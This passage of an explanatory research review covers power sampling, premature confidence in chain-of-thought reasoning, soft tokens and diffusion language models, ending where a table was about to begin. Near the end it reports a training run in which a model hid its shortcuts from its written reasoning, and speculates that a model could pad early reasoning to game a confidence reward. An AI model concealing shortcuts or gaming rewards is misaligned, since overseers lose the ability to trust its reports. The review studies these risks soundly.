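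It would therefore make the St. Basil's problem worse. If each of the four tokens in that example led to just one complete answer, ordinary sampling would pick one of the three right ones rather than "Mos" 61% of the time. That would fall to 48% at α = 2 and 30% at α = 4. Adding up the three right tokens' probabilities before squaring would instead give 71%.

### How to sample whole texts

Nobody can compute the sum in the power distribution directly, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. Karan and Du get around it with a Markov chain, a process that repeatedly revises a draft:

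1. Write a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything after it.
3. Accept the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min{1, [p(x′)/p(x)]^α × q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)}, where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After ten such attempts, add the next block and start again.

The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the sum that is impossible to compute cancels out. With enough attempts, the drafts would follow the power distribution. For answers of 679 tokens, the average in one test, the procedure generates about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

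A randomly chosen position is usually a poor place to revise. If a model chooses its method of proof at token 20 of 600, a random cut falls early enough to change the method only about 3% of the time. In a later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) cut where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. They prove, in a simplified model of reasoning, that the number of attempts needed then grows with the number of real decisions rather than tokens. Their version scored higher than random cuts on mathematics, programming and science questions.

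Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, avoid the revisions altogether. They prove that power sampling picks the next word w in proportion to

p(w)^α × ζ(w)

where ζ(w) is the sum of p(continuation)^α over everything that could follow w. The first factor is low temperature and the second looks ahead. In the example, ζ is 1 for *a* and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 for *b*, which turns 0.16 against 0.36 into 0.16 against 0.09. That is the 64% from before. Their program estimates ζ by writing several trial continuations for each promising word.

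*Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the choice afterwards. Its particle method generates 64 weighted candidates in parallel at low temperature. At every step it multiplies each candidate's weight by the sum of p(v)^α over all possible next tokens v. This factor is 1 if one token has all the probability and small if the probability is spread over many, so candidates that began with *b* lose three-quarters of their weight at the second word. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the method copies them and drops those with little weight. At the end it draws one candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

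The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B with α = 4. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, HumanEval programming problems and GPQA graduate-level science questions.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Time on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 49.8% | 64.0% | 21.7% | 1× |
| Temperature 0.25 | 62.8% | 72.0% | 29.3% | 1.2× |
| Most probable of 64 answers | 67.0% | 65.9% | 30.3% | not given |
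| Markov chain | 70.6% | 76.2% | 31.8% | 28× |
| Look-ahead | 70.8% | 75.6% | 32.8% | 2.5–3.5× |
| Particles | 71.5% | 78.1% | 33.3% | 1.6× |

Low temperature alone accounts for 13 of the 22 points gained on MATH500 and adds almost no computation. The particle method is fast because a graphics processor can extend 64 candidates at once, but it still takes as much computation as writing 64 answers.

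Karan and Du claimed that sampling from a base model with no further training nearly matches reinforcement learning. On MATH500, their Markov chain scored 70.6% with this model, while a version trained with GRPO on similar problems scored 74.0%. On HumanEval, the chain scored 62.2% and the GRPO version 56.1%. The programming results depend heavily on the set-up, though. The same base model at temperature 1 solved 32.9% of HumanEval in their test and 64.0% in the test by Azizi and colleagues.

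Sharpening too early can cut reasoning short. Qwen3-4B, a model tuned to reason at length, solved 46.8% of HumanEval at temperature 1 but 40.8% at 0.25. Azizi and colleagues report that strong sharpening from the first token tends to make the model finish quickly. They therefore raise α gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens, and the particle method then reached 50.6%. The schedule added about two points on MATH500 with another model.

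### Whether the samplers reach their target

In theory, the samplers draw from a particular distribution, but in practice they may not. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) examines them at realistic compute budgets. In one run of the particle method, the weights of 64 candidates became so uneven within 64 tokens that they were equivalent to about 8 equally weighted candidates. By the end, all the survivors descended from 6 different openings. The output hardly changed when α did, which shouldn't happen if α controls the result. The Markov chain behaved similarly, accepting almost any higher-probability proposal at high α and then getting stuck.

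A much simpler program recovered most of the gain. It generates several answers at low temperature and, at regular intervals, keeps and copies the most probable partial answers. The table's weaker result for the most probable of 64 answers is consistent with this, because that method drew complete answers from the base model and compared them only at the end.

Talwar and colleagues then fine-tuned models to follow the power distribution directly, and these models matched it much more closely than the samplers did. They were more accurate than low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks, mainly where the base model was already fairly good. Talwar and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from finding texts to which the model assigns high probability, and that matching the exact distribution adds little.

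*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) had more success with training. It uses a particle sampler to teach the model, which then needs to write only one answer per question. Accuracy rose by up to 23.0 points on MATH500 and 27.3 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with the untrained model at the same temperature. Training sharpened the models only mildly, equivalent to an α between 1.19 and 2.02, while the target in most of the other experiments was 4. Training also removes the main practical objection to power sampling, which is the computation needed to write many candidates for each question.

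### When a more probable answer is a worse one

A formula shows what sharpening needs in order to work. Let P be the chance that a sample is correct. As α increases, P changes at the rate

dP/dα = P(1 − P) × (average log p of correct texts − average log p of wrong texts)

where both averages are taken under the current, sharpened distribution. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the difference in brackets the self-reward gap. If it is positive, more sharpening helps. If it is negative, more sharpening does harm, and the gap can change sign as α grows.

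Sharpening relies on correct texts being more probable than wrong ones for the same question. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, tested this with eight decoding methods on six benchmarks, using models of up to 8 billion parameters. Across different questions, answers to which a model gave a higher probability were usually more likely to be correct. Among several answers to the same question, probability had no consistent relation to correctness. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable texts, but it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

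The relation across questions was strongest on MATH500, the source of many of the gains from power sampling. It was also stronger wherever the model was more accurate, so a method that relies on a model's probabilities will look best on tasks the model already does well.

Sharpening can even raise the chance that each sample is right and still produce a worse final answer. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, studied majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and returns the most common one. Suppose three different arguments lead to the correct result, each with a probability of 0.10. One wrong argument has 0.18, and 52 others have 0.01 each and all give different wrong results. With α = 2 the probabilities become:

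| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (three arguments) | 30% | 44% |
| Main wrong result (one argument) | 18% | 48% |
| All other wrong results | 52% | 8% |

A single sample is now more likely to be correct, but a majority vote over many samples has switched to the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues call this coverage mismatch. The usual check for lost variety measures the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If P is the chance that a single sample is correct, this equals 1 − (1 − P)^k, which rises with P, so the check would not detect the mismatch.

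Their other explanation is dose mismatch, meaning that the same α has very different effects on different questions. At α = 4, sharpening multiplies the odds between two answers by e³ᵈ, where d is the difference in their log-probabilities. If d is 0.1, the factor is 1.35. If d is 10, which is common for long answers, the factor is about ten trillion, and one answer gets almost all the probability.

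The tests covered three models on programming, olympiad mathematics and physics, with eight answers per question. Sharpened voting did worse than ordinary voting in seven of the nine combinations of model and subject, and better in the other two, both in programming. The largest loss was 18.5 points, for Nemotron-4B on the olympiad problems.

| Model and test | One answer | Ordinary vote | Sharpened vote | Repaired vote |
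|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-4B, olympiad | 21.5% | 34.1% | 15.7% | 33.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, olympiad | 59.2% | 64.7% | 62.9% | 64.7% |
| Ministral-8B, olympiad | 44.2% | 50.2% | 46.4% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-4B, physics | 18.9% | 23.9% | 16.9% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, physics | 69.4% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 72.8% |
| Ministral-8B, physics | 36.0% | 43.2% | 39.3% | 43.7% |

The first column shows that the sharpened vote still beat a single ordinary answer with every model except Nemotron. When the weights differ by factors of trillions, a vote among eight answers amounts to picking the most probable one, which loses the benefit of voting. Nemotron's results are more worrying because its most probable answers were worse than an answer taken at random.

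The experiment reweighted eight ordinary samples instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. Yang and colleagues prove that the two approaches agree as the number of samples grows, but eight is a small number, and fresh power samples might have included better answers. They also compared repeated runs of the particle method with a version that weighted the particles from a single run, and the two gave the same answer on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. Because that check weighted particles rather than ordinary samples, it doesn't settle whether reweighting eight ordinary answers is a good substitute for drawing power samples.

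Their repair ranks the answers to each question by probability and bases the weights on rank, with the weights levelling off near the top. In a group of eight, the most probable answer then counts for less than twice as much as the least probable. The repair mostly removes the damage. It improved on ordinary voting in five of the nine settings, by at most 1.5 points, and never lost more than about one point.

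### Whether sharpening reduces false statements

None of these sharpening studies counted false statements in answers to open factual questions. They scored mathematics, programs and science problems, where a wrong answer usually comes from faulty reasoning. Karan and Du also used AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges general helpfulness, but a judge can prefer a reply that contains errors. Zenn and Geiping came closest to testing knowledge, using medical exam questions. Probability tracked correctness across those questions, though less closely than in mathematics.

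Sharpening could reduce or increase hallucination. Suppose a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.3 and each of 70 dates 0.01. At α = 2 it would answer "I don't know" 93% of the time, because each date is so unlikely. But suppose a model explaining the crack in Mill Bridge's girder gives "the flood" a probability of 0.5, "corrosion" 0.3 and "unknown" 0.2. At α = 4 it would answer "the flood" 87% of the time. Sharpening should make scattered guesses less likely and a falsehood that the model already favors more likely, much as Krestnikov's models could learn a consistent false rule but not a random one.

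The wrong first tokens that Yeom and colleagues found in large tuned models are mostly of the second kind. In Llama-3.1-70B, the wrong token typically had 1.45 times the probability of all the right ones together. If each token led to only one possible ending, raising the probabilities to the power of 4 would increase that ratio to at least 4.4. Power sampling could still recover the right answer where the wrong token leads to many unlikely endings and the right token leads to a single likely one, but the first-token probabilities don't show how often that happens.

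## Settling on an answer early in a chain of reasoning

A model can also commit to an answer too early in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before its final answer. After a few sentences, it may favour one answer so strongly that nothing it writes later changes the result, even though the later text can still look like careful reasoning.

### Errors that later text defends

In the simplest case, a model answers first and explains afterwards. Muru Zhang and colleagues studied this in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime or whether a set of flights connects two cities. The models usually began with "Yes" or "No". When that first word was wrong, they often supported it with false statements, such as factors that don't multiply to the number. But when the researchers showed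 each model its false statements separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its errors and GPT-4 87%. Many of the false statements therefore came from fitting the explanation to the first word rather than from ignorance. The paper calls this snowballing, because one early error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

Reasoning before answering should help a model avoid committing too early, since the answer comes last. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the written reasoning determines the answer. It cut the reasoning short and asked the model to answer immediately. If a model gives the same answer without the second half of its reasoning, that half made no difference. Much of the reasoning often had no effect on the answer.

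### Tracing confidence through the reasoning

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, apply this test at eleven points in each chain of thought:

1. Let the model finish its reasoning and record its final answer.
2. Cut the text at 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of its length.
3. At each cut, ask several times for an immediate answer.
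4. Record the share of these answers that match the final one.

The eleven shares form the confidence trajectory. Suppose a model's final answer is that Mill Bridge closed because of a crack. If 15% of its immediate answers match this before any reasoning, 50% halfway through and 100% at the end, its confidence grew gradually. If the share is 95% throughout, the reasoning had almost no effect on the answer.

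Gai and colleagues classify the chains by ρ, the Spearman rank correlation between the shares and their positions in the text. The correlation is 1 if every share is higher than the one before. They call a chain prematurely confident if ρ is below 0.4.

This measure depends only on the order of the shares, not their size. A trajectory that rises from 90% to 100%, one point at a time, has a ρ of 1 and counts as gradual, even though the model had nearly settled on an answer at the start. A trajectory that moves up and down has a low ρ and counts as premature, even though the model may not have settled on an answer for most of the text.

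### Early confidence and flawed reasoning

Gai and colleagues collected chains of reasoning from two open-weight models with 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a version of DeepSeek-R1. Another language model, o3-mini, split each chain into single statements and checked them against the question and the earlier statements for contradictions, misreadings, ignored evidence and unsupported conclusions.

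| Questions | Flaws per chain, premature | Flaws per chain, gradual | Chains with a flaw, premature | Chains with a flaw, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 40.0% | 16.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 2.78 | 2.50 | 91.5% | 81.9% |
| LSAT (legal reasoning) | 5.84 | 4.36 | about 94% | about 94% |
| MuSR (long puzzles) | 1.14 | 1.05 | 66.1% | 63.3% |

Prematurely confident chains had nearly three times as many flaws as other chains on CSQA, but only a third more on LSAT and about a tenth more on the other two sets. The CSQA gap also shrank as the researchers raised the cut-off from 0.4 to 0.8. The premature group's average fell from 0.47 to 0.24 flaws, while the other group's stayed between 0.17 and 0.19. The researchers report that prematurely confident chains had more flaws at every cut-off on all the sets except MuSR.

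Wrong answers tend to come with bad reasoning, so the link between premature confidence and flawed reasoning could simply reflect differences in accuracy. To check this, Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison using only chains that reached the correct answer. On CSQA, with a cut-off of 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others, so accuracy alone doesn't explain the link.

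These counts rely on o3-mini's judgement, which may be less reliable than it appears. The most common flaw it reported was a final answer that contradicted the model's reasoning. In the paper's example, the question is which idea James would *not* like. The model reasons that James would probably favour "control model" and answers "manual". Gai and colleagues present this as a contradiction, but the question requires rejecting the option James would favour. For 83.8% of CSQA chains, a second monitor, DeepSeek-R1, agreed with o3-mini on whether the chain had any flaw, but two language models can make the same mistake.

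### Rewarding confidence that builds

Checking every statement with another model would add a lot of computation to training. Measuring a confidence trajectory takes only the model itself and a way to check answers, so Gai and colleagues turned it into a training signal they call progressive confidence shaping.

Their method adds a term to the advantage in GRPO, the measure of how far a response's reward is above or below its group's average. For each response, the program cuts the reasoning at six points (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%) and asks for ten immediate answers at each. The new advantage is

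A′ = (r − mean)/standard deviation − η × (c₁w₁ + … + c₆w₆)

Here r is the response's reward, c₁ to c₆ are the results at the six cuts, and η sets the strength of the new term. The scoring vector w is

w = (0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.5)

In training, each c is the share of immediate answers that match the correct answer rather than the model's own final answer. This lets the program use the same answer checker as the ordinary reward. A response with a wrong final answer can also earn some credit if the model's immediate answers were correct at some point in its reasoning. The method needs an answer key but no labels for individual reasoning steps.

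The table shows the effect on some invented trajectories. It assumes that η is 1 and that half the responses in the group are correct, so ordinary GRPO gives correct ones +1 and wrong ones −1.

| Course of the reasoning | Results at the six cuts | Sum | New advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | +1.0 |
| Steady rise | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | −0.7 | +1.7 |
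| Right after the midpoint | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | −0.9 | +1.9 |
| Right only at the end | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| Never right | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Right late, then wrong | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Right early, then wrong | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | +0.8 | −1.8 |

A steady rise scores well, but a sudden jump in the middle scores highest, so the rule rewards contrast between the early and late parts of the reasoning more than gradual growth.

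The largest early weight, on the 0% cut, has little effect. The model has written nothing at that point, so all its responses to a question have the same chance of a correct immediate answer. The term therefore adds roughly the same amount to each response and can't favour one over another. Most of the pressure against early commitment comes from the cuts at 20% and 40%.

The new term also helps when every response in a group is wrong. Ordinary GRPO then has no difference in reward to learn from, but the new term still gives a higher score to reasoning that came close to the answer than to reasoning that never did.

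### Results on Countdown, AIME and science questions

In Countdown, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. Gai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on an easier version and a harder one with larger numbers.

| Measure | Easy, ordinary GRPO | Easy, shaped | Hard, ordinary GRPO | Hard, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on one attempt | 79.2% | 81.4% | 19.1% | 61.1% |
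| Chains with a flaw | 29.0% | 23.0% | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| Correct chains with a flaw | 11.2% | 3.1% | 23.5% | 9.2% |

The monitor automatically counts a wrong final equation as a flaw, so most of the fall from 93.5% to 45.5% comes from the higher accuracy. The last row is better evidence that the reasoning itself improved.

Partial credit for wrong responses may also explain much of the gain on hard problems. To test this, the researchers applied the new term only to correct responses, and accuracy rose by 24 points instead of 42. They conclude that penalising early confidence improves accuracy even without partial credit. But under this rule almost every correct response gets a bonus, as the first four rows of the invented table suggest, so some of the 24 points could come from the larger reward for correct responses.

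The gains on competition mathematics were much smaller. Given 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 13 at least once, up from 11. On HMMT, another contest, the number rose from three to five. On a larger set of hard problems, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy with one attempt per problem rose from 32.2% to 35.1%. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.8 percentage points for three sizes of Qwen3.

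Gai and colleagues also added misleading hints to mathematics questions and counted how often the reasoning mentioned them. On AIME, the rate rose from 15.2% to 22.2% with the shaped model, which still left most of the hints unmentioned.

### Why hard problems and larger models are worse

On Countdown, the model settled on answers earlier in the hard version than in the easy one, even though a quick guess at a hard problem usually fails. After ordinary training, the average of the weighted sum was −0.276 on the easy version and −0.018 on the hard one, where a lower figure means that correct answers emerge later in the reasoning. Failed attempts also score about zero, so lower accuracy on the hard version explains part of the difference. Dividing each figure by the model's accuracy, as a rough correction, gives −0.35 and −0.09, so a large difference remains.

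Gai and colleagues explain it with two opposing forces. "Reasoning utility" is how much more accurate a model is when its confidence builds gradually than when it commits early. They estimate it by training one model with η at +1 and another with η at −1, the setting that rewards early commitment. "Reasoning accessibility" is how often the model produces gradual reasoning before training has had much effect.

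As problems get harder, utility first rises, then falls once they are so hard that the model fails whatever it does. Accessibility falls throughout because the model rarely produces a valid chain of steps, so reinforcement learning has few good examples to reward on hard problems. Some models trained on Countdown stopped writing any reasoning. When the researchers made one of these models explain itself, it solved 59 of 100 problems and the monitor found 169 flaws. A model that had kept writing its reasoning solved 98, and the monitor found two flaws.

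Larger models committed earlier even before reinforcement learning. Among Qwen3 base models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the share of prematurely confident chains on chemistry questions rose with size, including among correct answers. But larger models also know more chemistry, and early confidence is appropriate when a model can answer a question at once. The comparison can't separate that from a worse habit of reasoning. The benefit of the remedy didn't rise steadily with size, with gains on the science questions of 4.1, 2.9 and 5.8 points from the smallest model to the largest.

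### Other measurements of when a model commits

Cutting the text and asking for an answer is not the only way to find the point of commitment. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculate it from the model's own probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, they compute

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

after each token, where P is the total probability of the phrases that would state each answer. The model has committed once δ favours its eventual answer with at least 88% confidence and never switches back before the answer appears.

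Qwen3-4B had to answer simple arithmetic questions, such as whether four numbers add up to an even total, and write a short working before its verdict. On average it committed to an answer 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared, depending on the task and wording. This may not be premature, since the model can finish the sum before it reaches the line for the verdict. δ also tracks the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. In a task where the model got 84% right, it committed to eight of its wrong answers in the same way. The result depends on which phrases count as stating an answer, so δ is not a general measure of belief.

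Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, used a question about a user who wants a clean car, lives 100 metres from a car wash and asks whether to walk or drive there. The answer requires only the simple observation that the car has to be there, so the user should drive. Across 210 runs, Qwen3-8B recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, so 95% of its committed answers were wrong. Neither longer reasoning nor telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much. When instructed to use a fixed format with a slot for "Action", the model gave the wrong answer every time.

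A wrong answer doesn't show when the model settled on it, so Jo also used a second model that translates internal signals into words. Its reading just before the answer was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated text. The reading was "walk" even in five of the six runs where the first model then answered "drive". Walking may therefore be the first model's default answer, which further reasoning occasionally overrides. The samples are small, and the readings depended heavily on how Jo phrased the question to the second model.

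Agents face such choices repeatedly. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in its reasoning, they made the model choose one of four directions. They defined commitment as the point after which this forced choice no longer changed. Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning. When the model also stated a choice in its reasoning, it had nearly always committed earlier, typically by 523 tokens.

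Under this definition, the model could still change its choice. The researchers inserted a sentence saying the second-choice direction was correct. When the model gave its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, the sentence always switched the forced choice. Even at 0.95 or above, it did so 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of all cases. The model had stopped changing direction partly because its own reasoning contained no argument for another one.

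Pan, Xu and Shen (2026), in *The Image Still Has a Say*, looked for evidence a model still had but had stopped using. They scored the answer options at five points while Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned about pictures. In 33.8% of its errors, the wrong option took the lead by the midpoint and kept it, but the lead was very small. On average, the correct option led 0.285 to 0.268 at the start, and the wrong one led 0.285 to 0.266 a quarter of the way through.

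They then replaced the picture with a blank, blurred or unrelated one while keeping the reasoning the same. At the end of the reasoning, the real picture raised the correct option's probability by 0.074 and the wrong option's by only 0.015. The picture still supported the right answer, but the text had more influence. Their remedy keeps the reasoning and shifts some of the model's attention from the text to relevant parts of the picture when it writes the answer. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across six models and five tests. This modest gain shows that giving the picture more weight at the answer stage can correct some early errors without new reasoning.

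### First attempts in longer work

A similar habit appears in tasks that take much longer than a single answer. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results of an early round by the standards they apply to people, and the best models averaged 65%.

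*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six newer models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

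That preference could explain why the models revised so little, since a model that overrates its first draft is less likely to replace it. But the tests graded finished work and did not track the models' confidence, so the cause could also be instructions that favour speed or training on tasks that end after one attempt. The result still matters because these were the strongest public models, and most measurements of early commitment come from much smaller ones.

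### When early confidence is not a fault

A model asked for 7 × 8 should be sure of the answer before it writes any reasoning. Its confidence would stay at 100% throughout, a pattern that Gai and colleagues treat as a warning sign. Their training rule still gives a response that is right from the start an advantage of +1.0, but one that reaches the same answer after the midpoint can get +1.9. Accuracy on easy Countdown problems didn't fall, but nobody has tested the rule on factual questions, where reasoning often adds nothing.

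Changing the evidence, as Pan and colleagues did with pictures, tests more directly whether a commitment is premature. For Mill Bridge, one could rewrite the council's order to cite a failed bearing and see whether the answer changes.

Cutting off the text also forces the model to answer in the middle of an argument, which it rarely has to do in normal use, so it may give a guess that it would otherwise have gone on to check. A forced answer shows which option is most likely at that point, not whether the model has settled on it, and Okcu and colleagues' inserted sentences show how different these can be.

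Jo found a related problem by accident. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, reasoning seemed to lower the rate of wrong answers on the car question to between 45% and 95%, depending on the instructions. But 31 of the runs had reached the limit before giving any answer. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the rates returned to between 85% and 100%, so the averages at the lower limit were misleading.

A more serious worry about training is that a model might learn to look undecided. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less often, but took more of them without mentioning them. The paper gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

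Progressive confidence shaping scores the answers a model gives when it has to stop reasoning early, rather than penalising particular words. These answers are harder to fake than phrases such as "I'm not sure yet". But the score still affects which reasoning the model learns to write. A model could earn a higher reward by filling the first 40% of its text with distractions that spoil these early answers, then giving a solution it could have reached at once.

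The results offer some evidence against this. After training, correct chains had fewer flaws and acknowledged more hints, which would be unexpected if the model were only delaying. Neither result rules it out, because the monitor checks for bad logic rather than padding. A clearer test would measure confidence using something that played no part in training, such as δ or the model's internal signals, and check whether it also rises later.

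### Soft tokens and continuous thoughts

Another approach tries to avoid the early choice by having the model carry several possibilities forward at once. In ordinary reasoning, a model keeps only one token at each step.

A soft token does this by mixing tokens. A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. If it gives "flood" a probability of 0.6 and "corrosion" 0.4, the next input becomes

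0.6 × embedding of "flood" + 0.4 × embedding of "corrosion"

Soft Thinking uses such mixtures of tokens during the reasoning, then returns to ordinary tokens for the answer. Continuous thoughts skip tokens entirely. In Coconut, the best-known version, the model's last internal state becomes its next input. In theory, either kind of input could carry several hypotheses at once. Researchers have proved that a two-layer network can use continuous thoughts to search many paths through a graph in parallel.

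In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether real models do this. They first gave soft tokens to QwQ-32B, a model trained only on ordinary tokens. At intervals they replaced a soft token with its most probable component and compared the model's internal states with and without the replacement. The states were almost identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. The soft tokens often contained little mixture to begin with, because the model usually gave nearly all the probability to one token. When it spread the probability more widely, the choice was often between punctuation marks or prepositions rather than lines of argument.

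*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows that even a deliberately balanced mixture collapses. Backour blended the embeddings of three things with different colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", and asked the model for the colour. A faithful answer would give red a probability of 50%. Averaged over several such blends, the model gave the largest component's colour a probability of 99.5%.

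Backour compared trained models with random, untrained copies of the same networks to find out whether the design of the network or its training was responsible. He scored how well each preserved a mixture of two tokens, from 0 for a model that picks the larger component to 1 for perfect preservation. The untrained copy of Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.61 and the trained model 0.13. For the 0.8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.82 and 0.63. The design causes some of the loss, and training adds more, especially in the larger model.

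Even a network that preserved every mixture perfectly would have trouble over many steps, because each output becomes the next input. Suppose there are two options, and let u be the weight on the first minus the weight on the second. If neither has a built-in advantage, the next value is

u′ = tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the two options rank what should come next. With L = 4, a mixture of 55% and 45% becomes 97% and 3% after five steps. With L = 1, a mixture of 90% and 10% becomes 51% and 49%. Above L = 2 the larger option takes over, and below it the difference disappears. In either case the original weights are lost. Backour measured L in two trained models and found it mostly above 2, which favours collapse onto one option. Lowering L with a temperature setting only replaced one failure with the other.

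### What training changes

The collapse develops during pretraining. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fed equal mixtures of tokens to versions of Pythia-1B saved at successive stages of training. Early versions spread their predictions widely, while later ones increasingly settled on a single token in the final layers. Log loss rewards a model for concentrating its probability on the one token that comes next, so training doesn't push it to keep a mixture intact.

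Training an existing model to use continuous thoughts did not restore the ability. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained GPT-2 with the Coconut method on puzzles that require following a chain of relationships. It solved 99.0% of them, and the same share when they removed the continuous thoughts. The model's internal states already favoured the final answer at the first step, so it had learned to commit early and carry that answer through the remaining steps. Three other models lost at most one percentage point of accuracy without continuous thoughts.

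Models trained from scratch with continuous thoughts behaved differently. In a small two-layer network, removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. At intermediate steps, the network favoured the correct next link but kept substantial probability on the alternatives. Wide networks did better than deep ones of the same size. A two-layer network with about 15 million parameters reached 96% accuracy, compared with 72% for a narrower one with twelve layers. So networks can learn to hold several options at once, but the evidence comes from tiny models and a puzzle with a 40-token vocabulary.

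*Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, by Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), used reinforcement learning to train larger models with soft tokens. Reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to compare, but a soft token is a fixed mixture with no random choice in it. They therefore added random noise to each mixture and rewarded correct final answers. This let them train Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, with reasoning hundreds of tokens long.

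On a single attempt, the models did about as well as those trained with ordinary tokens. Over 32 attempts, they were more likely to find at least one correct answer, so the training preserved more variety between attempts. But they performed best when they used ordinary tokens after training, choosing one at each step. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on carrying several hypotheses through a single chain of reasoning.

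## Delaying and revising the answer in diffusion models

A masked diffusion model can delay choosing a token by leaving its position blank until it has written more of the surrounding text, which is simpler than using a soft token. It could therefore finish its reasoning before filling in the answer, even if the answer comes first on the page. But it can also fix the answer while most of the reasoning above it is still blank.

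### How a masked diffusion model fills in text

During training, a program hides a random share t of the tokens in a real text, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give a training loss that amounts to

(1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions. This is the usual log loss, counted only at the blanks and adjusted for how many there are.

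The model starts with a row of blanks, which researchers call the canvas. At each step it predicts a token for every blank but keeps only its most confident predictions. Keeping several tokens per step makes these models fast, and some write thousands of tokens per second.

The order in which a model fills in tokens depends on its confidence, not on their position. Suppose it is explaining why Mill Bridge closed, and the last line is "The cause was ___". If it gives "flood" a probability of 0.8 there, and no word in the rest of the explanation a probability above 0.6, it writes "flood" first. A standard masked diffusion model never changes a token it has written, so the rest of the explanation has to fit "flood", even though the reader sees the reasoning before the conclusion.

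One remedy is a rule that keeps the answer's position blank while the model fills in the reasoning. The deferred commitment method of Shu, Tian and colleagues is a version of this. The other remedy lets the model choose an answer early but revise it later, by turning the word back into a blank or overwriting it.

### How often the answer comes first

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, recorded when each token became permanent. They call a token committed at the first step after which it stays visible and the model never masks it again. For each response they computed

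g = t* − τ

where t* is the median commitment step of the answer's tokens and τ is the median for the reasoning printed before it. If g is negative, the response is "answer-first".

They compared unrestricted decoding with a rule called frontier gating, which lets the model fill only positions

i < f + 16

where f is the left-most blank. If f is 40, the model can fill positions 40 to 55, and an answer at position 300 has to wait. The model still makes predictions for the whole canvas, but it can keep only those near the left-most blank.

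The table shows results for LLaDA-8B, an open-weight diffusion model, on 1,069 GSM8K questions with a canvas of 512 positions. Both instructions specify the format of the final answer, and the second adds "Let's think step by step".

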